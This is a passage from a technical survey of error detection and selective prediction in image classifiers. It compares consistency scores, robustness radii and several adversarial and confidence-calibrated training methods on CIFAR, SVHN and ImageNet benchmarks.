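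Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested mild image changes instead of attacks and found that consistency mostly did not add information beyond softmax confidence. The six changes were a two-degree rotation, a slight change in brightness, a slight change in contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of these changes that leave the prediction the same with how little the confidence moves.

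They begin with an inequality. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the logits and $m$ the logit margin. For class $j$ to overtake the predicted class, it must gain at least $m$ on it, so

$$m \le \Delta_j - \Delta_{\hat{y}} \le |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_{\hat{y}}| \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

Whether the prediction changes depends on the margin, which can be computed from the original output, and on how the logits move. Kalita and Singh prove that if this movement is unrelated to correctness among images with the same logits, no consistency score can improve on the best possible score computed from the logits alone. The same reasoning applies to the radius, with the slope in place of the movement.

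To test this condition, they sorted images into ten groups by margin and checked whether the logits moved further for wrong predictions than for correct ones within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected from random ranking. Across all margins, the consistency score separated wrong predictions from correct ones less well than softmax in every family of networks. Its AUROC was 0.819, against 0.876 for softmax, in convolutional networks with only the last layer retrained, and 0.904 against 0.920 in networks trained fully on CIFAR-10. Consistency also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

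The inequality does provide a guarantee of stability that takes little compute. Kalita and Singh measured how far the six changes moved the logits of 1,000 unlabelled images and used the largest movements to set a threshold on the margin. At most 5% of new images from the same source should then have a margin above the threshold and still change their prediction. The share never exceeded 0.3% in any of 84 runs. On average, 23% of images had margins above the threshold, and 98.9% of the predictions on them were correct, compared with 82.6% for the rest. But the rule only thresholds the margin, so it adds no information about which predictions are wrong beyond what the margin already provides.

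Averaging the results of extra passes through the network can still help. On the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the mean confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary softmax confidence.

Consistency was useful when something had made the confidence scores misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring was the most useful single change (0.878 against 0.753), probably because it removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring is likely to have depended on the noise. However, combining consistency with confidence helped little unless the researchers could fit the combination on labelled examples with similar noise.

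On a mixture of clean images and images attacked with PGD at 2/255, the consistency score separated errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.32 for softmax. An attacker who knew about the score could evade it by also making the new prediction stable under the six changes. At 4/255, images attacked this way looked more stable than clean ones, but only 6% of these attacks changed the prediction, compared with 98% of ordinary attacks.

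For predictions with confidence above 0.90, Kalita and Singh found that the share of changes that left the prediction intact was barely better than chance at detecting errors (AUROC 0.508), while the margin reached 0.773. This seems to contradict Yan and Weng, who found the radius most helpful for confident predictions. But an attack follows the direction in which the prediction is weakest, and a small rotation or light blur may hardly move the image that way. Making all six changes stronger reduced the consistency score's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755.

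Distance can also mean distance from typical images of a class. *ShiftGuard* (2026) measured how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class and found that adding this distance to softmax confidence did not improve error detection. The two scores often disagreed, with a rank correlation of only about 0.39, but the disagreement seemed to be mostly noise, so low agreement between scores doesn't mean that the second adds useful information.

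### What adversarial training might change

Adversarial training penalises steep slopes. If it reduces the steepest ones most, slopes become more alike, and the radius should rank images more like the logit margin does. If confidence fell most on easily attacked images, as in the two-class derivation, it would also come to reflect distance. In either case, the radius would add less information.

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measured how well the two rankings agree in 32 adversarially trained models, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They estimated the radius of every test image with FAB and compared it with the logit margin using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of image pairs that both measures order the same way minus the share they order differently. For 30 of the models, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the two measures ordered 84%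 to 93% of pairs the same way.

The exceptions were the models by Ding's group ($\tau = 0.28$) and Xu's group (0.43), whose training methods enlarge small radii directly. These methods may work partly by changing the slopes of individual images, which would make the margin track the radius less closely. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict the radius from the features that feed the last layer, which raised $\tau$ to 0.57 and 0.62. The features of these two models therefore contain information about distance that the logit margin lacks.

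If adversarial training evens out slopes, we would expect the high agreement seen in the other models. But agreement could be just as high in normally trained networks, which Ngnawé and colleagues didn't measure. They think the radii of those networks may be meaningless because nearly every image lies very close to the boundary. Agreement also wasn't higher in the models with better robust accuracy.

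The radius could help even if its ranking of predictions agrees closely with another score's. The AUROCs of two scores can differ by up to the fraction of correct-incorrect prediction pairs that the scores order differently. If $\tau$ is 0.75 and the scores disagree on these pairs as often as on all pairs, the difference can be up to 0.125, about six times the advantage RR-BS had over softmax on CIFAR-10. Ngnawé and colleagues used the margin to find predictions that an attack could change, and note that such a score doesn't show whether a prediction is wrong.

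None of these studies trained the same network with and without adversarial training and ranked the errors of each version by both confidence and radius, which would settle the question. Yan and Weng found that radius ranked errors better in an adversarially trained network than in a standard one, but they give no softmax score for the adversarially trained network, so ranking by confidence may have improved just as much. Kalita and Singh tested no adversarially trained networks. Bennette and colleagues ran out of time to test adversarial distance on classifiers defended against attacks, which reviewers of their 2021 paper had asked about.

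## Training that widens the margin only for correct predictions

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs every training image in the direction that raises its loss. Yan and Weng propose Radius Aware Training (RAT), which does this only for images that the network currently classifies correctly. When the network misclassifies an image, RAT perturbs it in the direction that lowers the loss, towards the decision boundary. Yan and Weng want correct predictions to have large radii and errors to have small ones, so that the radius can be used to tell them apart.

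RAT's loss for an image $x$ with true label $y$ is

$$L_{\text{RAT}} = \begin{cases} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) & \text{if } \hat{y}(x) = y \\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) & \text{if } \hat{y}(x) \ne y \end{cases}$$

Yan and Weng add to this the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean image, with equal weight. They find the perturbation with a single FGSM step, adding $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ to a correctly classified image and subtracting it from a misclassified one. The true label stays the same in both cases.

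### One training step

The two-class linear classifier described earlier, in which $y f(x)$ is positive for a correct prediction, shows the effect of each kind of perturbation. The logistic loss weights each image's gradient by $1/(1+e^{y f(x)})$. Suppose the budget is large enough to shift the output by 2. The table shows the results for a correctly classified image with $y f(x) = 3$ and a misclassified one with $y f(x) = -1$.

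| Training image | Perturbation | $y f$ after it | Pull on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | 3 | 0.05 |
| Correct | Raises the loss (ordinary and RAT) | 1 | 0.27 |
| Wrong | None | −1 | 0.73 |
| Wrong | Raises the loss (ordinary) | −3 | 0.95 |
| Wrong | Lowers the loss (RAT) | 1 | 0.27 |

For a correctly classified image, RAT does the same as ordinary adversarial training. The perturbation makes an easy image harder to classify, so the image has more influence on the update. The update moves the boundary away from the image and shrinks the weights, both of which enlarge the radius.

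For the misclassified image, RAT uses a version that has crossed the boundary and is classified correctly, whereas ordinary adversarial training would use one deeper in the wrong region. The update still moves the boundary towards the original image, but less than a third as strongly. As in reversed training, it also enlarges the weights, which shrinks the radius.

RAT still corrects errors, because the clean loss adds its own pull of 0.73 on the wrong image, for a total of 1.00. Yan and Weng write in the paper that training pulls errors closer to the boundary, and on the project page that errors are "allowed to remain near" it. Both descriptions fit the example, because an image with $y f(x) = -5$ would still add a pull of 0.95 after RAT's perturbation, whereas an image that the perturbation carries across the boundary adds much less.

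In a linear classifier, the two kinds of update counteract each other because all images share the same weights, which one update shrinks and the other enlarges. RAT can work as intended only if the network becomes less sensitive around its correct predictions than around its errors. A deep network can do this, but it learns from errors on training images, and users need to detect errors on new images. RAT gives a misclassified new image a small radius only if it resembles images that the network misclassified during training.

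### Results against OpenMix

RAT's closest rival is *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a method designed for misclassification detection. OpenMix adds a "reject" class to the network and blends each training image with an outlier, an image that belongs to none of the classes. A blend of 70% cat and 30% outlier gets the label 70% cat and 30% reject. The network learns to give lower confidence to inputs that fall between the known classes and everything else, which ordinary training largely leaves out. After training, OpenMix ignores the reject class and uses softmax confidence as usual.

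OpenMix needs outliers. In Yan and Weng's comparison, it used 300,000 extra images for CIFAR and 1.8 million for ImageNet, while RAT used none. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Dataset and network | Standard, softmax | OpenMix, softmax | RAT, softmax | RAT, radius (RR-BS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 4.43 | 2.01 | 2.36 | 1.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 5.09 | 5.96 | 3.77 | 3.60 |
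| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 50.40 | 34.39 | 41.11 | 39.10 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 76.65 | 71.79 | 69.23 | 67.73 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 69.69 | 65.53 | 64.99 | 71.85 |

With the better of its two scores, RAT has the lowest AURC in four of the five rows. OpenMix has a clearly lower AURC on CIFAR-100 with the WRN-28-10, where its AUROC is also higher (0.9018 against 0.8928 for RAT with the radius). RAT hardly changes accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the WRN-28-10 reached 97.60%, compared with 97.55% after standard training, and the largest loss was 0.7 percentage points, for the ResNet-110 on the same dataset.

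Yan and Weng report that RAT reduces AURC by up to 29.3% and FPR95 by up to 21.62%. Both figures match the CIFAR-10 results for the ResNet-110 compared with a standard network using softmax, but the second is a difference in percentage points (38.21% against 16.59%). RAT's lead over OpenMix, its nearest competitor, is smaller. On the WRN-28-10, its AURC is 20% lower than OpenMix's, but its FPR95 is slightly worse, at 13.7% against 12.2%.

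On ImageNet, RAT with the radius has an AUROC of 0.8465, below the 0.8644 of a standard network with softmax. RAT with softmax reaches 0.8679, practically the same as OpenMix's 0.8674. Yan and Weng started from a trained network and trained it for another 80 epochs, and RAT's accuracy is 77.29%, against 76.20% for the standard network. By the AUGRC formula given earlier, this higher accuracy accounts for more than four fifths of the small improvement that RAT with softmax makes over the standard network, so little of it comes from better ranking.

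Yan and Weng tuned their scores on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with 15 types of corruption. Their method beat the baselines on every type, in both AUROC and FPR95. Zhu and colleagues report that OpenMix also helps, raising a ResNet-110's average AUROC from 0.733 to 0.804 on the most severe corruptions.

RAT's main advantage is that it needs no extra data, but OpenMix may need less extra data than its 300,000 images suggest. Zhu and colleagues got a notable improvement using Gaussian noise as the outliers, though real images worked better. They also report results for FMFP, which uses no extra data and trains the network toward flat regions of the loss. On CIFAR-10, FMFP gave a wide ResNet an AUROC of 0.957 and an AURC of 2.28. RAT with softmax has a lower AUROC (0.937) and a slightly higher AURC (2.36), although its network is about one percentage point more accurate.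 Yan and Weng don't compare RAT with FMFP.

### The ablation

RAT is based on the idea that training should treat errors differently from correct predictions. Yan and Weng tested this by training the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 in four ways and ranking each resulting model's errors by the radius.

| Training | AUROC | AURC × 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.9261 ± 0.0053 | 4.08 ± 0.27 |
| Adversarial | 0.9548 ± 0.0069 | 1.88 ± 0.48 |
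| Reversed adversarial | 0.9503 ± 0.0077 | 2.54 ± 0.61 |
| RAT | 0.9585 ± 0.0034 | 1.60 ± 0.19 |

Plain adversarial training achieves nearly nine tenths of RAT's gain on both measures. The remaining difference in AUROC, 0.0037, is about half the standard deviation for adversarial training. The reported standard deviations come from three random splits of the test images, so they probably don't include the variation between training runs, and the true uncertainty is larger. The ablation therefore gives no good evidence that lowering the loss on misclassified images helps.

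It also conflicts with the finding that motivated RAT. On a ResNet-18, adversarial and reversed adversarial training left the AUROC unchanged at about 0.83. On the WRN-28-10, both raised it substantially, even though they push the boundary in opposite directions. Yan and Weng's experiments don't show why, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

The two results may come from different datasets. Yan and Weng don't name the dataset for the ResNet-18, but its AUROC of 0.83 is closer to those of their standard networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (0.85 to 0.87 with softmax) than to those on CIFAR-10 (0.90 to 0.92). Adversarial training might help the radius rank errors when there are ten classes but not when there are many. The architecture could also matter, since a larger network may be better able to lower its sensitivity around correct predictions without lowering it around errors.

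Another possible explanation is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Yan and Weng used it in all their RAT training. On its own, it raised the softmax AUROC of the WRN-28-10 from 0.8980 to 0.9341, close to RAT's 0.9373. If the adversarial and reversed runs in the ablation used mixup and the standard one didn't, that would explain why opposite objectives gave such similar gains. But mixup probably doesn't fully explain RAT's results. On the ResNet-110, it lowered the AUROC from 0.9238 to 0.8987, while RAT with softmax raised it to 0.9412. Zhu and colleagues also found that mixup made a wide ResNet worse at ranking its errors on CIFAR-10. The experiments lack a control network trained with mixup alone and scored by radius.

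A shortage of training errors would explain why RAT and adversarial training had such similar results. Zhu and colleagues point out that deep networks often misclassify few or none of their training images. When there are no errors, RAT reduces to adversarial training plus the clean loss. A network that trains for 500 epochs and reaches 97.6% accuracy on test images probably makes few training errors for RAT to treat differently, except early in training. Mixup complicates this explanation because RAT's formula assumes one label per image and a blended image has two. Depending on how the code handles blends, many of the nearly even ones could count as misclassified.

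The choice of score can't easily explain the conflict, since Yan and Weng appear to have used the radius in both experiments. But the score does affect how much the choice of objective matters in practice. Switching from softmax to the radius raises the RAT-trained network's AUROC by 0.021, almost six times the difference between RAT and adversarial training. The ablation doesn't cover softmax, so RAT might have a larger advantage with that score, or no advantage at all.

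### A budget 31 times smaller

RAT loses so little accuracy because Yan and Weng keep the perturbation budget at 0.001 on every dataset, about 31 times smaller than the usual 8/255. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports an average clean accuracy of 84.9% on CIFAR-10 over ten runs of ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 with the same architecture, a WRN-28-10. These networks made about six times as many errors as the RAT-trained one. Even if their confidence separated errors from correct predictions as well as the radius does for RAT, with an AUROC of 0.9585, their AUGRC would be about 13 times as high.

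In exchange, the networks at 8/255 kept 50.8% accuracy under strong attacks. Yan and Weng used a budget of 0.001 and don't report robust accuracy, but there is little reason to expect much of it at that budget. After this training, the median correct prediction of their ResNet-18 had a radius about a tenth of 8/255. The adversarial training in their ablation is therefore closer to mild data augmentation than to the training that produces robust models, so neither its good result on the WRN-28-10 nor its poor result on the ResNet-18 can show whether robust models rank their errors well.

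### Misclassified images in robust training

The usual budget leaves many more training errors to treat differently. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, found that a small CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially at 8/255 still misclassified 13% of its training images. When they retrained it without perturbing those images, robust accuracy fell drastically. Leaving the same number of correctly classified images unperturbed had only a slight effect. On the misclassified images, the weaker FGSM attack worked as well as ten steps of PGD, but changing the loss had a large effect.

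Their method, MART, therefore perturbs all images to raise the loss and treats errors differently in the loss itself. With $x'$ for the perturbed image, it minimises

$$L_{\text{MART}} = \mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

BCE is cross-entropy with an extra penalty on the most probable wrong class. The second term penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images, much as TRADES does. Its weight, $1 - p_y(x)$, is near 1 for a badly misclassified image and near 0 for an image classified correctly with high confidence.

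This term could have the opposite effect to RAT on the radius of an error. A network can reduce the penalty around a misclassified image by keeping its wrong prediction stable, which would move the boundary further from the image. The BCE term counteracts this by pushing the prediction towards the true label. MART is designed to improve robust accuracy, which doesn't depend on the radius of the remaining errors, but a wide margin around those errors would make them harder to reject.

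MART's gain in robustness is also smaller than it first seemed. On a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues measured 55.6% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD, against 47.6% for ordinary adversarial training. With stronger attacks on a WRN-28-10, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports 51.9% for MART and 50.8% for ordinary adversarial training, and MART's clean accuracy is four percentage points lower. With extra unlabelled images, MART has no advantage in robust accuracy. The paper attributes the smaller gain to gradient masking, in which weak attacks fail because the network's gradients are misleading. In an extreme case, a large MART network's accuracy fell from 71.1% under PGD to 60.6% under the stronger attacks.

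*A3T* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2022) is much closer to RAT and appeared more than two years before it. It perturbs each misclassified image away from its *predicted* class, which in a two-class problem is the same as RAT's loss-lowering perturbation. Altinisik and colleagues wanted to reduce overfitting. Ordinary adversarial training moves a misclassified image deeper into the wrong region, often among images of another class, and a large network then bends its boundary to fit the moved image. They object to penalties like the one in TRADES because these reinforce wrong predictions along with right ones, and they think MART does the same.

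On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10, A3T reached 89.0% clean accuracy and 52.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Altinisik and colleagues list 87.1% and 44.0% for ordinary adversarial training, but the 44.0% is a weak baseline, because others obtained 50.8% with a shallower network and early stopping. The gain in clean accuracy is therefore more convincing than the gain in robust accuracy.

A3T's robust accuracy seems to contradict MART's experiment, in which robustness depended on attacking the misclassified images. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues chose those images in advance and never perturbed them, whereas A3T checks every image at each step and attacks it as soon as the network classifies it correctly. RAT does the same, so its treatment of errors may be compatible with robustness at larger perturbation budgets.

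Whether it would then help with rejection is unknown. Altinisik and colleagues measured accuracy and robustness for A3T, and Wang and colleagues did so for MART, but neither group measured how well its method ranks errors. Sournac and colleagues compared seven training methods on selective prediction at 8/255 but did not include RAT, MART or A3T.

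## Training for low confidence on perturbed inputs, and rejecting by a second score

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label to every perturbed image. A system that can reject inputs doesn't need every label to be right, because it can reject wrong predictions if their confidence is low enough. Several groups have therefore trained networks to be less confident on perturbed images, or to produce a second score for detecting wrong predictions made with high confidence. An attacker can target the confidence or the second score as well as the label, so the results depend heavily on how strong the test attacks were.

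### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, changed both the attack and the label used in training. The usual attack lowers the probability of the true class. Theirs looks for the most confident wrong answer, which is the one most likely to pass a confidence threshold:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{k \ne y} \; p_k(x+\delta)$$

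The training label for the perturbed image is a mixture of the one-hot label, which gives the true class a probability of 1, and the uniform distribution over all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

The larger the perturbation, the closer the label is to uniform. Stutz and colleagues set $\rho$ to 10, which makes the change very steep. With ten classes, the targets are:

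| Perturbation, as a share of the budget | $\lambda$ | Target for the true class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 |

Half of each batch consists of clean images with ordinary labels, so the network still learns to classify.

The method is meant to handle attacks that were not used in training. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to be confident up to the edge of the perturbation budget. The network can't sensibly extend that confidence in every direction, because larger perturbations eventually reach images of other classes, but it can extend a uniform output indefinitely. Stutz and colleagues also give a small example in which their method avoids the usual loss of accuracy. Two images with different labels lie exactly $\epsilon$ apart, so an attacker can turn either into the other. The best solution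 under ordinary adversarial training gives both images the same output, which misclassifies the rarer one. Their method classifies both correctly because it trains the network to give a uniform output only on the perturbed copies.

They chose the threshold from clean images alone, so that the system rejected at most 1% of correct predictions. On SVHN this gave a threshold of about 0.6. The next table shows the error rate under attack among images that the attacker could get the system to accept. Both methods used half clean and half perturbed images for training, and both could reject inputs.

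| Attack | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, confidence-calibrated | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| $L_\infty$, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| $L_2$, length 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| $L_0$, 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the method was slightly worse against the attack it had trained on and much better against the $L_2$ and $L_0$ attacks. Its error rate on clean images before any rejection was also lower, at 10.1% compared with 16.6%.

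On SVHN, the best single attack run against Stutz and colleagues' network produced an error rate of 23.6%, but pooling the successes of all 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. They took the larger gap to mean that their network was harder to attack. It could equally mean that each run missed many effective perturbations, which a better attack would find.

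### Results under stronger attacks

Stronger attacks found perturbed images that the confidence-calibrated network misclassified but did not reject. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, counted an image as a failure if the system misclassified or rejected the clean version, or accepted a wrong prediction for any perturbed version within the budget. On CIFAR-10, the network succeeded on 43.7% of images under the attack that Stutz and colleagues had used, but on 27.7% under a combination of stronger attacks. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice that used in training, the stronger attacks lowered the rate from 38.2% to 8.8%.

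An ordinary adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold did better than the confidence-calibrated network under the strong attacks, with 50.0% at 8/255 and 10.5% at 16/255. On MNIST, the confidence-calibrated network kept its advantage, with a success rate of 75.5% at a budget of 0.4, compared with 0% for the ordinary one. These tests used only $L_\infty$ attacks, so they do not show how much of the large $L_2$ advantage was real.

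Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already reported a similar drop in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*. With a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correct predictions, the confidence-calibrated network's accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images was 51.7% under 100-step PGD, but 34.2% under an attack that tried each wrong class in turn. The same change of attack lowered a TRADES network's accuracy only from 57.6% to 53.7%.

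Chen and colleagues also object that rejection has a downside. If a car's classifier rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in. When they also counted rejections of images perturbed by up to 5% of the budget as failures, the confidence-calibrated network failed on every CIFAR-10 and SVHN test image. The ordinary network's failure rate on CIFAR-10 rose only from 50.0% to 50.1%. Five percent of the 8/255 budget is less than half of one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

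The label formula makes this outcome likely. With ten classes and a threshold of 0.6, the target for the true class falls below the threshold once the perturbation exceeds 5.7% of the budget. The network is therefore trained to reject images it could easily have classified, and an attacker who only wants the system to stop answering needs just a very small perturbation.

The method has held up better on corrupted images than on attacked ones. Pang and colleagues tested ten types of corruption on CIFAR-10 images, and after rejection the confidence-calibrated network was more accurate than TRADES on all ten. That may be the more useful result for users who expect fog and blur more than attacks.

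### Softer labels for easily attacked images

The "calibrated" in the method's name refers to perturbed images. The method does little for calibration in the ordinary sense, on clean images. Qin and colleagues, in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, measured an ECE of 2.4% on CIFAR-10 with confidence-calibrated training and 2.5% with normal training. On CIFAR-100, confidence-calibrated training had the worse ECE, 8.0% against 6.1%. Their own method, AR-AdaLS (adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing), aims to improve calibration on clean images and never trains on perturbed ones. It uses an attack only to measure how close each image is to the decision boundary.

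The method builds on the finding that classifiers are poorly calibrated on easily attacked images. Qin and colleagues sorted the test images by the length of the shortest $L_2$ perturbation that changed the prediction and split them into ten equal groups. Accuracy and confidence both rose with this length. Confidence was higher than accuracy in every group on all three datasets, but the gap was close to zero for the images that were hardest to attack. Predictions on easily attacked images also varied more between training runs. The most easily attacked images were better calibrated on ImageNet than on the other two datasets, and Qin and colleagues suspect this is because ImageNet's larger training set reduced overfitting.

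AR-AdaLS sorts the training images into ten groups in the same way. Each group $r$ has its own target probability $q_r$ for the true class, which starts at 1, and the other classes share the remainder equally. After each pass through the training data, the method compares confidence with accuracy in the matching group of held-out images and updates the target:

$$q_r \leftarrow q_r - \eta\,\big(\mathrm{conf}_r - \mathrm{acc}_r\big)$$

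If the most easily attacked group has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.70, a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 lowers its target from 1 to 0.985. The target keeps falling after each pass until confidence and accuracy agree. A group with no gap keeps its one-hot labels. Sorting the training images by confidence instead would not work, because a large network's confidence is near 100% on almost all of them.

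| ECE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 2.5% | 6.1% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Label smoothing, same for all images | 1.1% | 2.8% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.6% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 6.9% |

(The clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 columns come from different networks.)

Accuracy did not change significantly. On clean images, the gain over methods that need less computation is small, since temperature scaling alone reached 0.8% on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling did less well on CIFAR-100, at 4.3%. The clearest gain is on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but it doesn't fully carry over to corrupted CIFAR-100 images. On those, temperature scaling reached 14.0%, while AR-AdaLS reached 14.2% with distances measured once in advance and 13.2% with distances measured repeatedly during training, which is much slower.

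AR-AdaLS can reduce overconfidence, but it can't correct the underconfidence common among adversarially trained networks, because its target can't rise above 1. Qin and colleagues also didn't measure how well confidence ranked errors below correct predictions. Xia and colleagues found that ordinary label smoothing makes rejection worse. AR-AdaLS might avoid this because it softens labels most where errors are most common, but that is a guess.

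### Training on correct predictions with low confidence

Cheng and colleagues start from the opposite fault. Their inverse adversarial attack keeps the prediction correct but makes its confidence as low as possible, by minimising

$$-\log p_y(x+\delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x+\delta)$$

The first term favours the true class, and the second, which has a fixed weight $\lambda$, favours a uniform output. The sum is smallest when the true class has probability $(1+\lambda/K)/(1+\lambda)$. With the paper's $\lambda = 5$ and ten classes, that is 0.25, and each of the other classes gets 0.083. A larger $\lambda$ would lower the confidence further, but it would also shrink the lead of the true class, so an attack that stopped short of the minimum would change the prediction more often. In one example, a network recognised a Samoyed dog with 40.1% confidence, and after a perturbation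 of 0.03 it still recognised the dog, with 2.3% confidence.

Inverse adversarial training adds such images to the training set with their true labels, which trains the network to keep its confidence high on them. Training on calibration attacks, covered later, is similar.

At a perturbation of 0.03, the attack produced a gap of 0.69 between the accuracy and the confidence of a normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The printed formula and the text disagree about the sign of this gap, but its size is roughly consistent with 94% of predictions being correct at a confidence of 0.25. Ordinary adversarial training gave some protection. Confidence-calibrated training left the network more vulnerable than normal training did, as expected, since it teaches a network to lose confidence at even the slightest perturbation. Inverse adversarial training resisted the attack best, and combining it with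 ordinary adversarial training preserved the latter's robust accuracy.

This evidence is thin because the paper is visibly a draft, with two empty results tables. It also compares training methods only on perturbed images, so the comparisons don't show whether the method would correct the underconfidence that *RobustBench* found on clean images.

### Confidence and rectified confidence

Pang and colleagues keep the ordinary confidence and add a second score. They start from what they call true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the *true* class, which can't be computed in use because the true class is unknown. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 53.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD. With the threshold again set to reject at most 5% of correct predictions, rejecting by ordinary confidence raised accuracy to 57.2%, and rejecting by true confidence would have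 raised it to 88.8%.

Among predictions with confidence above 1/2, true confidence perfectly separates correct predictions from wrong ones, whatever caused the errors. If a prediction is correct, its true confidence equals its confidence, so it is above 1/2. If it is wrong, the true class gets at most the remaining probability, so true confidence is below 1/2.

The true class is unknown at test time, so Pang and colleagues train a small extra network to help estimate the true confidence $p_y(x)$. This network reads the classifier's internal features and outputs a number $A(x)$ between 0 and 1. Multiplying this number by the confidence $c(x)$ gives the rectified confidence $c(x)\,A(x)$, which training pushes towards $p_y(x)$. The ideal $A(x)$ is therefore $p_y(x)/c(x)$, which is 1 for every correct prediction.

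Their theorem allows for errors in $A$. Suppose that at the inputs in question

$$\Big| A(x) - \frac{p_y(x)}{c(x)} \Big| \le \frac{\xi}{2} \quad \text{for some } \xi \text{ with } 0 \le \xi < 1$$

A similar bound on the ratio of the two also suffices. Under either bound, among inputs whose confidence exceeds $1/(2-\xi)$, the rectified confidence is above 1/2 for every correct prediction and below 1/2 for every wrong one.

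The proof takes two lines. For a correct prediction, $A$ is at least $1-\xi/2$, so

$$c\,A > \frac{1}{2-\xi}\cdot\frac{2-\xi}{2} = \frac12$$

For a wrong one, $p_y$ is at most $1-c$, so

$$c\,A \le (1-c) + \frac{c\,\xi}{2} = 1 - \frac{c\,(2-\xi)}{2} < \frac12$$

With $\xi = 0.2$, for example, the confidence must exceed 0.556. At confidence 0.6, a correct prediction has a rectified confidence of at least 0.54, and a wrong one has at most 0.46.

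The theorem is correct, but it assumes that $A$ estimates $p_y/c$ well, which is most of the difficulty in detecting errors. For a very confident prediction, this ratio is 1 if the prediction is right and almost 0 if it is wrong, so a network that estimates it well can already detect errors. The estimate must also be good on the attacked image, where an attacker can mislead $A$ along with the classifier. If $A$ is no better than a constant guess of 1/2, $\xi$ can be as large as 1. The confidence would then have to exceed 1, so the theorem would cover no inputs. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that $\xi$ is unknown in use, since computing it requires the true label. They reply that the guarantee still holds for any inputs that meet the condition, even if nobody can identify them.

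They also estimate that 70% to 90% of clean CIFAR test images may qualify, arguing that learning $A$ to within $\xi = 0.1$ is comparable to a classification problem with 20 classes. For attacked images, they refer to the performance of certified classifiers, which can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes a prediction. One of the best of these in 2021 had a provable accuracy of only 33% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

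In practice the second score adds little. Under a hundred steps of PGD, it raised accuracy after rejection from 57.3% to 58.2% and the AUROC from 0.768 to 0.776. Rejection raised accuracy much more under AutoAttack, from 48.6% to 84.3%, because the remaining errors are easy to catch. AutoAttack returns the original image wherever it fails, and its successful attacks are not designed to get past the rejection rule. Pang and colleagues also attacked both scores at once and found a small advantage for the second score. Chen and colleagues found none with their own attacks. The failure rate on CIFAR-10 was 51.2% with rectified confidence and 50.0% with plain confidence.

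Another option is to make the first score more stable instead of adding a second. Sournac and colleagues do this with evidential adversarial training, and their results appear later.

### Detection at one distance, classification at half of it

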